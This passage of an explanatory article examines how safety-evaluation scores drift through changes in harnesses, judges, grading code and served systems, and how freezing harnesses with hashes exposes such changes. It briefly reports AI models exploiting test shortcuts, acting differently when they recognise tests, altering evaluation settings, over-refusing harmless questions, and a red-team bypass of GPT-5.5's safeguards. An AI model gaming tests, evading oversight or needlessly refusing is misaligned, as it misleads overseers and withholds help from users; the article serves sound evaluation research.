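# Frozen evaluation harnesses and silent drift in AI safety measurement

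## What produces a safety score, and how it can change without the model changing

A safety evaluation is a test that developers, governments or outside assessors run on an AI model to estimate how much harm it could cause or help someone cause. The result is usually a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses. Developers use these scores to decide whether to release a model, which filters to put around it and what to train next. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a developer that calls a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The evaluation harness is everything besides the model that helps produce the score: the test items, the prompts around them, any tools the model may use, the sampling settings, the grader and the code that adds up the grades. A change to either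 the model or the harness can change the score.

Suppose a developer tests two successive releases of a chatbot on 500 harmful requests. The older release refuses 455 of them, or 91%, and the newer one refuses 475, or 95%. The whole improvement is twenty items, and any of the following could account for it:

- The newer model is safer. It declines harmful requests that the older one would have answered.
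- The items differ. Someone replaced a few requests, and the new ones are easier to recognise as harmful.
- The prompt changed, perhaps by one added line reminding the model of its safety policy.
- The developer switched to a new judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers), and the new judge counts evasive replies as refusals.
- A longer time limit lets the model finish replies that the harness used to cut off and mark as failures.
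- Chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same items gives a somewhat different count.
- The developer trained the model on these requests or close relatives of them, and its refusals of other harmful requests did not rise.

A reader who sees only that a safety score rose from 91% to 95% will assume that the model became safer. Silent drift occurs when something else caused the change and the reported score doesn't reveal it, so the score no longer means what it meant before. Instrument drift is silent drift caused by a change in the harness, such as new items, a new prompt, a new judge or a new time limit, while the model stays the same.

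### The path of one test item

One of the 500 items is a request for a phishing e-mail aimed at hospital staff. In Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), the item passes through all three parts of an evaluation: a dataset, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that grades them.

In the dataset, each request is paired with a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for the grader. By this point, evaluators have usually chosen a subset of the available items. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, randomly sampled 1,000 items from most of the benchmarks that had more.

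The harness then wraps the request in a prompt, often with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). This wrapping can change the score a great deal. *Augur* (2026), which used language models to rehearse decisions about product releases, tested the same fine-tuned model with two prompts and measured 0% accuracy with a generic prompt and 73% with the other. The model scored 0% because it gave verdicts outside the five that the grader accepted. A refusal test is less likely to fail this way, since a refusal can take almost any form, but it is still sensitive to wording. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that small differences in prompts can produce large differences in scores and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task.

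Next the harness sends the prompt to the model with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. UK AISI's software also lets evaluators cap the number of messages, tokens (word fragments) or seconds, retry failed runs, and set how many errors to tolerate before the whole evaluation fails. If the model reaches a limit while still reasoning about the phishing request, there is no reply to grade, and evaluators need a rule for whether to count the run as a refusal, count it as a failure or leave it out.

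Many current tests give the model tools and let it work through many steps. These tests require an agent harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes from the evaluation harness that runs and grades the test. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out its actions and updates the record, and one determines when to stop. The limits set on a run can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the highest budget tried.

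The score also depends on the grader. Suppose the model declines to write the e-mail but explains what makes such e-mails convincing. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" records a refusal. A judge model might record either a refusal or compliance, depending on its instructions, and two human reviewers might disagree. Anthropic notes that model-based graders give varying results and need calibration against people. They also make plain mistakes. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models matched OpenAI's o3 in one jailbreak scenario once it allowed for grader errors. Even a faithful rerun may need a different judge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used the judge from each benchmark's original paper only where that model was still available in a public repository.

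The aggregation code then combines the grade for the phishing item with 499 others into one number. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* discarded a model's score when more than 75% of the items were unscorable, so a score that it kept could rest on as little as a quarter of them. Evaluators must also choose how to count repeated attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts scores about 42% if the rule requires three successes in a row. Choosing what to count can change a score by more than most differences between models. The independent evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

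The last step is a decision threshold, the score at which the developer takes a stated action. Suppose the developer releases a model without an extra filter only if it scores 94% or above. The newer chatbot passes with 475 refusals, but it would have failed if the judge had graded six of those replies the other way.

### Benchmark, harness and what can be frozen

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the benchmark from the harness. The benchmark consists of the tasks, data, reference answers and metric. The harness is the software that calls the model, handles errors, computes scores and reports them. A sound benchmark run on fragile software gives unreliable scores. Studying drift requires a broader definition of "harness" that includes the benchmark, because a change in either the benchmark or the software can change the score.

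Zhao and colleagues examined 57 evaluation harnesses and classified 16,560 problems that users had reported. Code that ran but computed wrong results accounted for about 8% of all problems and 26% of those at the scoring stage. They point out that a fault in ordinary software tends to make a test fail outright, whereas a fault in an evaluation harness can appear as a small shift in the score. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could alert users when a score worsened between runs, and 22.8% could attach any measure of uncertainty to a score.

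Studies disagree somewhat about how much a harness can change a score, and the best evidence concerns coding agents, not refusal tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring in which changing only the agent harness shifted GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is more sceptical. On a set of hard coding tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness. It did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but their direction varied from model to model. An evaluator who changes the harness therefore cannot make old scores comparable by adding a fixed correction, and has to rerun the older model on the new harness.

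The alternative is to keep the harness still. A frozen harness is one whose every part the evaluators fix and identify before they see results, so that any change creates a new, named version. They can freeze three things:

- Freezing the code, which covers prompts, settings, limits, grader and aggregation, is meant to prevent instrument drift from changes in how the test runs.
- Freezing the data, meaning the items and their reference answers, is meant to prevent a score from rising because the questions became easier.
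- Freezing the decision thresholds is meant to prevent anyone from moving the bar after learning which side of it the model fell on.

A frozen evaluation harness can still be corrected, as long as the corrections are disclosed. After publishing the system card (the safety and capability report) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its checks for unintended solutions on a web-research benchmark. The new checks flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks behind them and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. It lowered the published score for the unchanged model from 86.81% to 86.57% and recorded the reason in a changelog.

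### What 500 items can show

The developer uses these 500 requests as a sample of all the harmful requests of this kind that people might send. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as random draws from such an unseen population, which allows us to use ordinary survey statistics. This assumption is generous for safety tests because people usually write or select the items by hand, so the results below hold only for requests like the ones in the sample.

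A sample gives a fair estimate only if the developer has not fitted the model to it. Evaluators therefore keep a holdout set, which is a group of items left out of development and used to estimate performance on new cases of the same kind. For example, when Anthropic had Claude devise fixes for alignment failures in other models, it judged the fixes partly on evaluations Claude had not seen while devising them. A holdout set becomes less reliable once developers make choices based on its results, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

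The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one random sample to another. For items that the grader marks simply as refused or not, with a refusal rate p on n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a 95% refusal rate on 500 items, this gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097, or about one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Across repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the population's true rate. The newer release's interval runs from 93.1% to 96.9%. The older release, at 91%, has a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 88.5% to 93.5%.

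The two intervals overlap slightly, but the releases should be compared using the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. For two separate samples, the standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 1.6 points. The difference of 4 points then has an interval from 0.8 to 7.2, which excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 items instead of 500, the interval would run from about −3 to 11, and the same rise from 91% to 95% would not be enough to distinguish the releases.

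If both releases answered the same 500 items, Miller recommends analysing the difference item by item. If twenty requests moved from answered to refused and none moved the other way, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points, and the evidence for a real change is much stronger. If 43 moved towards refusal and 23 away from it, the net gain is still twenty refusals, but the standard error is back at 1.6 points.

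Related items make a score less precise. Fifty requests in ten phrasings each make 500 items but carry less information than 500 unrelated requests. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. The same increase here would widen the interval for the difference to roughly −2 to 10, so the improvement would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

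This arithmetic accounts for only one of the listed causes, random sampling variation. If a lenient new judge reclassifies twenty evasive replies as refusals, the result is the same 95% with the same narrow interval, and a larger sample would make the false improvement look more certain.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A higher score can be good or bad, depending on what the test measures. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, when evaluators try hard to draw out the ability. A higher score on such a test means more potential for harm. A low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model may have refused the tasks, or the harness may have lacked a tool or a large enough budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to report the result as a lower bound when performance is still improving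 at the largest feasible budget.

A test of behaviour, or propensity, asks what a model tends to do. Anthropic puts safety evaluations in this category because they check whether the model did the right thing given a certain input. Refusing more harmful requests is an improvement, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the model must also be tested on harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how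 much, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. A score could therefore improve partly because a model is better at spotting tests.

A safeguard test measures how well protections such as filters, monitors and trained-in refusals hold up against someone trying to get past them. The score depends on how hard the attacker tries. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers attacked GPT-5.5 with a custom harness that carried a single bypass pattern from turn to turn, and that they got prohibited hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A test with simpler prompts would have supported a much narrower claim.

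The refusal rate in the example does not belong wholly to either of the last two kinds. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, groups refusal testing with safeguard testing, while Anthropic's definition would make it a test of behaviour. The bare model's refusal rate reflects what training achieved, while the finished product's rate also includes whatever the filters catch. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing both. If the 91% came from the bare model and the 95% from the product with its filters on, the two releases could contain the same model.

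## Changes in graders, software and deployed systems

A later score can differ from an earlier one because the harness changed, because the system under test changed, or by chance. To separate these causes, let S(M, H) be the average score that system M would get on harness H over many runs. Any single run differs from this average by a random amount e. If a developer measures system M₀ on harness H₀ in spring and system M₁ on harness H₁ in autumn, the measured score changes by

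[S(M₁, H₁) − S(M₁, H₀)] + [S(M₁, H₀) − S(M₀, H₀)] + (e₁ − e₀).

The first bracket is the change in score caused by using the new harness on an unchanged system. Instrument drift occurs when this change isn't zero and can't be detected from the reported score. The second bracket is the change in score caused by testing the new system with an unchanged harness, which is what a developer comparing two models wants to know. If the system changed behind an unchanged model name, for example because the provider adjusted a filter, the second bracket measures served-system drift. The last term is random variation.

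Both brackets contain S(M₁, H₀), the new system's score on the old harness, so an evaluator who has discarded the old harness can't calculate either. Suppose the developer from the refusal example kept the old judge, and it labels 460 of the newer release's 500 saved replies as refusals, where the new judge labeled 475. Fifteen of the twenty extra refusals then come from the change of judge. The other five come from the model or from chance, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of five on 500 items.

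Regrading saved replies isolates a change in the grader because the replies stay fixed. A change in the prompt or the tools affects what the model writes, so the evaluator has to run the same model again to isolate it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to products that a judge model scores continuously. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people labelled beforehand. A change in the product can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the procedure detected judge drift in all 60 runs. The common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to mistake random variation for drift.

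### Two agent leaderboards

The most detailed evidence of silent faults in a harness comes from Liu's November 2026 audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. Liu examined two public rankings of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the leaderboard of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, by recomputing scores from the published records without running any agent.

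In HAL's airline test, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, an agent harness written for this benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose harness. On the 41 tasks that involve the reservation database, Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose design makes agents much less accurate.

Many of Generalist's recorded failures had never been graded. The benchmark grades a conversation only when the agent uses a tool that ends it (such as a transfer to a human) or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without triggering either, and the software stored the ungraded conversation as a failure. HAL therefore graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own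 rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied.

Some of that gain overstates Generalist's performance. Most of it comes from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark counts as passed whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. But all 23 of the newly passing conversations on those tasks contained the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. Generalist still trails on seven of the nine models, down from eight.

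Nobody had changed the harness between the two sets of runs, so the fault was there from the start rather than caused by drift, and freezing the harness would have preserved it. The case still shows how a single table can contain scores from effectively two different instruments, one that graded nearly everything and one that graded half.

HAL's cost figures had a similar problem because its logging software could record the same model call twice, once for a wrapper library and once for the provider's software inside it, and HAL added up both records. Whether this happened depended on which software path a run took. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the doubling affected only about half the runs, it changes which agents look economical.

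The third HAL fault affects anyone who reads the records to see what an agent did. The grader works out the correct final state of the database by replaying the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment added those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

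The largest errors came from regrading. τ²-bench lets users regrade saved conversations with newer code so that old results stay comparable. For its telecom tasks, the regrading command identifies "solo mode" runs, which have no simulated customer, by checking for one particular agent name. Four of the saved files came from a solo agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. A recent release had made the replay more lenient, so the command warned about individual calls and continued instead of stopping with an error. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17.

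Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, some costs are overstated, Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and users should remove the reference solution's steps before analysing an agent's actions. The archived numbers remain unchanged. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to the report on their benchmark by 3 November, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval. Audits need checking too. Liu's first method for identifying graded conversations missed 73 of them, and Liu later posted a correction.

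The grading fault in HAL lowered scores, but faults can also raise them, which is worse in a safety test. Gilda and Gilda (2026) report in *Position* that their own evaluation harness recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two parts written in different programming languages. They missed the fault in software tests and when inspecting the outputs, and found it only by going through the database. They also changed their results format 13 times in five weeks, and warn that without version numbers an analysis script can silently compare scores from incompatible formats.

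### How often rerunning a test changes the verdict

These cases show that large silent errors occur, but they are little evidence of how common such errors are, since Liu set out to find faults in two leaderboards. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) found much more stability. The researchers reran 1,929 saved evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses test results to choose between its versions. They graded each saved piece of code six times, three with ample computing power and three with very little.

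The reruns disagreed with the archived verdict in 23 of 1,929 evaluations, or 1.19%. In seven of these, someone had since revised the list of tests that the code must pass. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the researchers' isolated containers couldn't reach. The last seven all concerned one task, did not recur on a second machine, and remain unexplained. Random variation was rarer, with only two evaluations giving mixed verdicts across the three well-resourced runs. Rebuilding the containers from newer software changed 16 verdicts.

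None of this changed which version of the agent came out best or how its three variants ranked, but the margins were wide. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favor to erase the lead. Ding and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to close decisions. In the refusal example, changing 1.19% of verdicts would change about six of 500. If all six went against the newer chatbot, that would be just enough to push it below its 94% threshold.

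The study also tested a deliberate change to a grader. Some developers cut graders off from the internet so that agents can't download solutions, and supply the software packages that the tests need in advance. On 11 coding tasks chosen because this might cause problems, the researchers supplied only the packages that the reference solution uses. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but the new grader rejected 6 of 15 other solutions that the original grader had accepted, because they needed different package versions. The tasks are not a representative sample, so 6 in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens, but the result shows that checking a revised grader only against reference solutions can miss changes in what it accepts.

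### Changing the judge

Code either passes its tests or fails them, which helps explain the stability that Ding and colleagues found. Refusal tests often rely on a judge model, whose verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same saved replies, which six models had given to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the instructions. Rewording that kept the same structure and framing accounted for as much as 20.1 percentage points.

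The effect varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Copyright requests had the largest swing, at 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and requests about chemical and biological weapons moved by 4.3. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest almost regardless of the wording, while models in the middle changed places. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't determine which instructions were most accurate.

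Zhang also tried different judge models, but the results are hard to interpret because the judges received different instructions. GLM-5 marked 14.2% of replies as harmful on average, and Sonnet marked 7.9%. In the main experiment, however, Sonnet averaged about 17% with the instructions that GLM-5 received, so with the same instructions GLM-5 was if anything the more lenient judge.

The choice of grader can reverse a safety ranking. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated graders to replies that Llama-2 and Llama-3 gave under GCG, an automated attack on a model's refusals. Human reviewers judged the attack successful 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With HarmBench's own classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama-3 look safer, though the difference was not significant after correction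 for multiple tests. With OpenAI's moderation tool, they were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama-3 look less safe. The classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 replies, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. With each of the other six graders, the two models' rates were within a percentage point of each other. Under all eight graders, a second, much stronger attack succeeded far more often than GCG.

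Developers also replace a judge with a newer version of the same model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on machine-learning research proposals, keeping the proposals and instructions fixed. They describe the score that judge version v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v),

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of the item on several criteria, w_v for the weight on each criterion, b_v for general leniency, and g_v for the conversion to the scoring scale. A new version can change any of these, with different consequences:

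- If only b_v changes, scores rise or fall but the items stay in the same order. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly a change of this kind, and made scores about a third of a standard deviation more lenient.
- If the weights w_v change, some items swap places. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The average barely moved, so a check of the average would have missed the change.
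- If g_v becomes too flat, different items get the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals an identical score, although it still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each.

An evaluator can't predict from the version number whether a newer judge will be stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one, but the newer Qwen judge was more lenient. These results may not carry over to safety tests, since a judge's performance can depend on the task. The Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

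Other evidence suggests that many judge changes do little harm. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 family as judges on four datasets. Accuracy on the paired comparisons changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. This is only limited reassurance, because two judges can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is more relevant to safety measurement. Its findings about models that refuse harmless requests held up under a second judge, and the two judges disagreed mainly about ambiguous replies, such as those with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A change of judge is therefore riskiest when many of a model's replies are ambiguous, or when a new model evades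 requests that the old one plainly refused.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Scores from a stable harness can still change if the provider changes the product. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

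A provider can change a deployed system without changing the model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tool access and the routing of requests between models as other parts that can change, and notes that current governance rules focus mainly on the model itself. Some model names are also meant to stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Of the nine model providers in the study, seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough information for an outsider to match the system now answering requests to the one tested.

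*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a separate audit of documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, came to the same conclusion. It checked whether a published evaluation could be traced to the product in use, which required a versioned record of what the developer tested, a way to see which version is answering now, and a clear account of when a change calls for new tests. No provider's public documentation met all three requirements. In four small experiments, behaviour also varied with the host, the language and the date, but without a traceable link it was impossible to establish why. Both studies measure what providers disclose, so neither shows how often a provider changes a product in a way that matters for safety.

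Even a dated version name can cover many configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months, 69,600 times in all, and recorded the code OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may only reflect different hardware or serving software, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers, so these counts don't measure changes in behaviour. But an outsider can't use the code to confirm that today's system is the one someone tested last month.

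The most direct way to detect a change in behaviour is to repeat the same test on the product. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does this with BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written biology prompts. One part measures how many hazardous requests a model refuses, and the other measures how many benign or borderline questions it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November. Its refusal rate on the hazardous requests stayed near 99%.

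Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise. Even if only 100 of the 542 prompts were benign, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples would be about 7 points. SecureBio also traced the change to how often the API (the interface through which software reaches the model) blocked requests outright, which suggests that the filters around the model were responsible. Anthropic's later report on its Fable and Mythos 5.2 models is consistent with this explanation. It describes continuing work to reduce false alarms by the company's safety classifiers.

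Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous requests fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later because the API blocked fewer of them. In an earlier comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 46% to 74%, as API blocks almost entirely replaced refusals written by the model. Rates for most of the other models that SecureBio tracks held steady.

SecureBio could detect these changes because it kept the test fixed. With the same harness on both dates, the first bracket in the formula is zero, and any difference larger than chance must come from the served system. If SecureBio had replaced some of the benign questions in early November, a rise from 37% to 57% could have meant looser filters or easier questions. The developer's launch score wouldn't have revealed the change, because it covers only one date.

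### A correct fix that reorders a ranking

A correction that the maintainers announce in advance is a harder case for the definition of instrument drift. Release 1.0.1 of τ²-bench fixed errors in how it graded banking tasks. The maintainers warned in the release notes that banking scores from before and after the change were not comparable, and said the fixes would only raise scores, except for one corrected answer that could cause a failure. Liu regraded saved conversations with both versions, so all changes in score came from the grading code. No pass became a fail, but the new scores still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among the 17 leaderboard entries. Gemini 3 Flash, itself unchanged, rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

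The first bracket is clearly not zero here, so the instrument changed. But τ²-bench warned its readers and published the scores before and after the fix, so this was not silent drift on its own leaderboard. It would become silent drift if a developer quoted Gemini 3 Flash's new banking score beside another model's old one without naming the release. Whether a change counts as silent drift therefore depends on how someone reports the score, not on whether the correction was right. Under the old ranking, some successful conversations counted as failures, which is a good reason to adopt the fix and regrade every entry, but old and new scores still measure different things.

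An earlier τ²-bench release counts as instrument drift because someone who saw only two airline scores could not have known that they came from different tests. The release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the fixes but did not warn that scores were no longer comparable, though a careful reader might have suspected it. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. The change to Claude Opus 5.5's filters was similarly served-system drift, because Anthropic mentioned its work on false alarms in a report about other models, published four days after SecureBio had measured the effect. For release 2.0.0, the τ²-bench maintainers put the new results on a separate tab of the leaderboard and warned against comparing them with the old ones.

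## How a harness is frozen

The maintainers of τ²-bench could warn users that old and new banking scores were not comparable because they knew they had changed the grading. Evaluators often don't know. A routine software update can alter a judge's instructions or break a tool without anyone editing the test. Freezing a harness is a procedure for making such changes visible:

1. The evaluators fix every part that can affect the score. This means the test items, the prompts, the container image (a packaged copy of the operating system and software in which the test runs), the dependencies (outside software packages that the harness relies on), the sampling settings, the judge snapshot (a dated version of the judge model), the scoring code and the rules for excluding runs.
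2. They compute a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each part.
3. They record the hashes before the run.
4. They give every later change a new version and keep the old one.

Dependencies are easy to overlook. UK AISI lists a fault in Inspect that made streamed replies fail with version 3.31 or later of OpenAI's software library. An evaluator who let that library update automatically could have seen runs fail without having changed the harness. Updates can also change default settings. In May 2026 tidyverse, which publishes software for the R programming language, changed its judge's default instructions to encourage brevity, because judges tended to "talk themselves out of" a reasonable score. The new wording may well grade better, but anyone who relied on the default was grading with different instructions after updating.

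The scoring formula needs fixing too. Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, scores each attempt at an office task as

S = G(0.65C + 0.35P)(1 − E),

where C is the share of correctness points earned, P rates how the agent went about the task, E is a penalty for unnecessary tool calls and G lowers the score after a safety violation. Xiao recomputed 39 sets of results with equal weights on C and P. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but at least one entry moved 14 places. Someone free to choose the weights afterwards could have done that entry a large favour.

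Exclusion rules can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a chatbot refuses 468 of the 500 harmful requests and complies with 22, and the other ten runs end without a reply. If the evaluators count the missing replies as failures, the score is 468/500, or 93.6%, and the chatbot misses the 94% threshold. If they leave them out, the score is 468/490, or 95.5%, and the chatbot passes. Either rule is defensible, so the evaluators should choose one before they know which result it gives.

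### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but a tiny edit gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

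Evaluators can hash each file, list the results in a document called a manifest, and then hash the manifest:

hᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ), h = SHA-256(manifest listing h₁, …, hₖ).

The single string h identifies every file on the list. If the evaluators publish h in March and release the files in October, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the files haven't changed since March. The items can stay private until then, because the hash of 500 long requests reveals nothing useful about them.

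A matching hash shows that two files are identical. It leaves several other things unproved:

- **Use.** An evaluator could publish the hash of one scoring script and run another. The harness should check the hashes when it starts and write them into the log, but outsiders still have to trust whoever ran it.
- **Timing.** A hash in the evaluator's own notes could date from after the results. Publishing it, or lodging it with an outside body, before the run settles the order of events.
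- **Selection.** An evaluator could freeze ten harnesses and report the most flattering one. Only a record of every planned run would expose that.
- **Quality.** A faulty grader has a perfectly valid hash.
- **Repeatability.** Identical files can still give different scores by chance.

An evaluator who uses a judge model through a provider's API can hash the judge's instructions but not its weights. The evaluator therefore has to trust the provider to keep serving the same model under the same dated name.

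Agents under test have sometimes altered evaluation settings, so evaluators must keep the harness and its recorded hashes out of their reach.

### A manifest for a refusal test

The manifest for an imagined test called Refusal-500, version 1, could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Part | What the evaluators fix | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 harmful requests, with notes for the grader | 9f3a…c2 |
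| Prompts | System prompt and the template around each request | 41d7…0e |
| Container image | Operating system and installed software | b806…5a |
| Dependencies | Exact version of every outside package | e12c…97 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, one reply per item, at most 2,000 tokens | 5d90…3b |
| Judge model | Dated snapshot of a hosted model, temperature 0 | Provider's dated name only |
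| Judge instructions | Definition of a refusal, including rules for partial help | 07be…f4 |
| Scoring code | Refusals divided by 500 | c45f…18 |
| Exclusion rules | Two retries after a server error; a missing reply counts as a failure; more than ten missing replies void the run | 2a6d…e9 |
| Calibration set | 200 replies that people have already graded | 8813…7d |

Beside the manifest, the evaluators record the dated name of the system under test, the date of the run and whether the system's filters were on. They can commit to a decision threshold in the same record. If they discover in June that two of the requests are duplicates and replace one, the hash of the items changes and the test becomes version 2, but a score from March is still a score on version 1.

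The manifest has to match what ran. According to UK AISI's *Task Configuration*, a temperature that a user supplies when launching a test overrides the one in the test's definition. Two people could therefore run the same version of a test at different temperatures. UK AISI's software also has options for scoring items that ended in an error and for stopping a test early based on the items already scored. Both options affect which replies count, so the manifest should record them.

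Xiao froze an evaluation of 68 office tasks in this way, under a label dated 11 May 2026. Each result is recorded with the agent harness version, the timeout and retry rules, and hashes of the grading code. With the tasks and grading fixed, Xiao could change the agent harness alone. Across three harnesses, the number of tasks that one model completed on all three attempts varied by as much as 13 out of 68. If the record had left out the agent harness, a reader could easily have attributed that difference to the model.

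The 68 tasks are stable, but they aren't a fair sample of office work, because Xiao tried out candidate tasks on six models and favoured those on which the models' results differed. A score can show that one configuration beats another on these tasks, but not how often either would succeed in an office.

### Version numbers in Inspect Evals

A hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment or replaces half the test items, so a reader can't tell from the hash which of these happened. Version numbers can show the difference if the maintainers assign them well.

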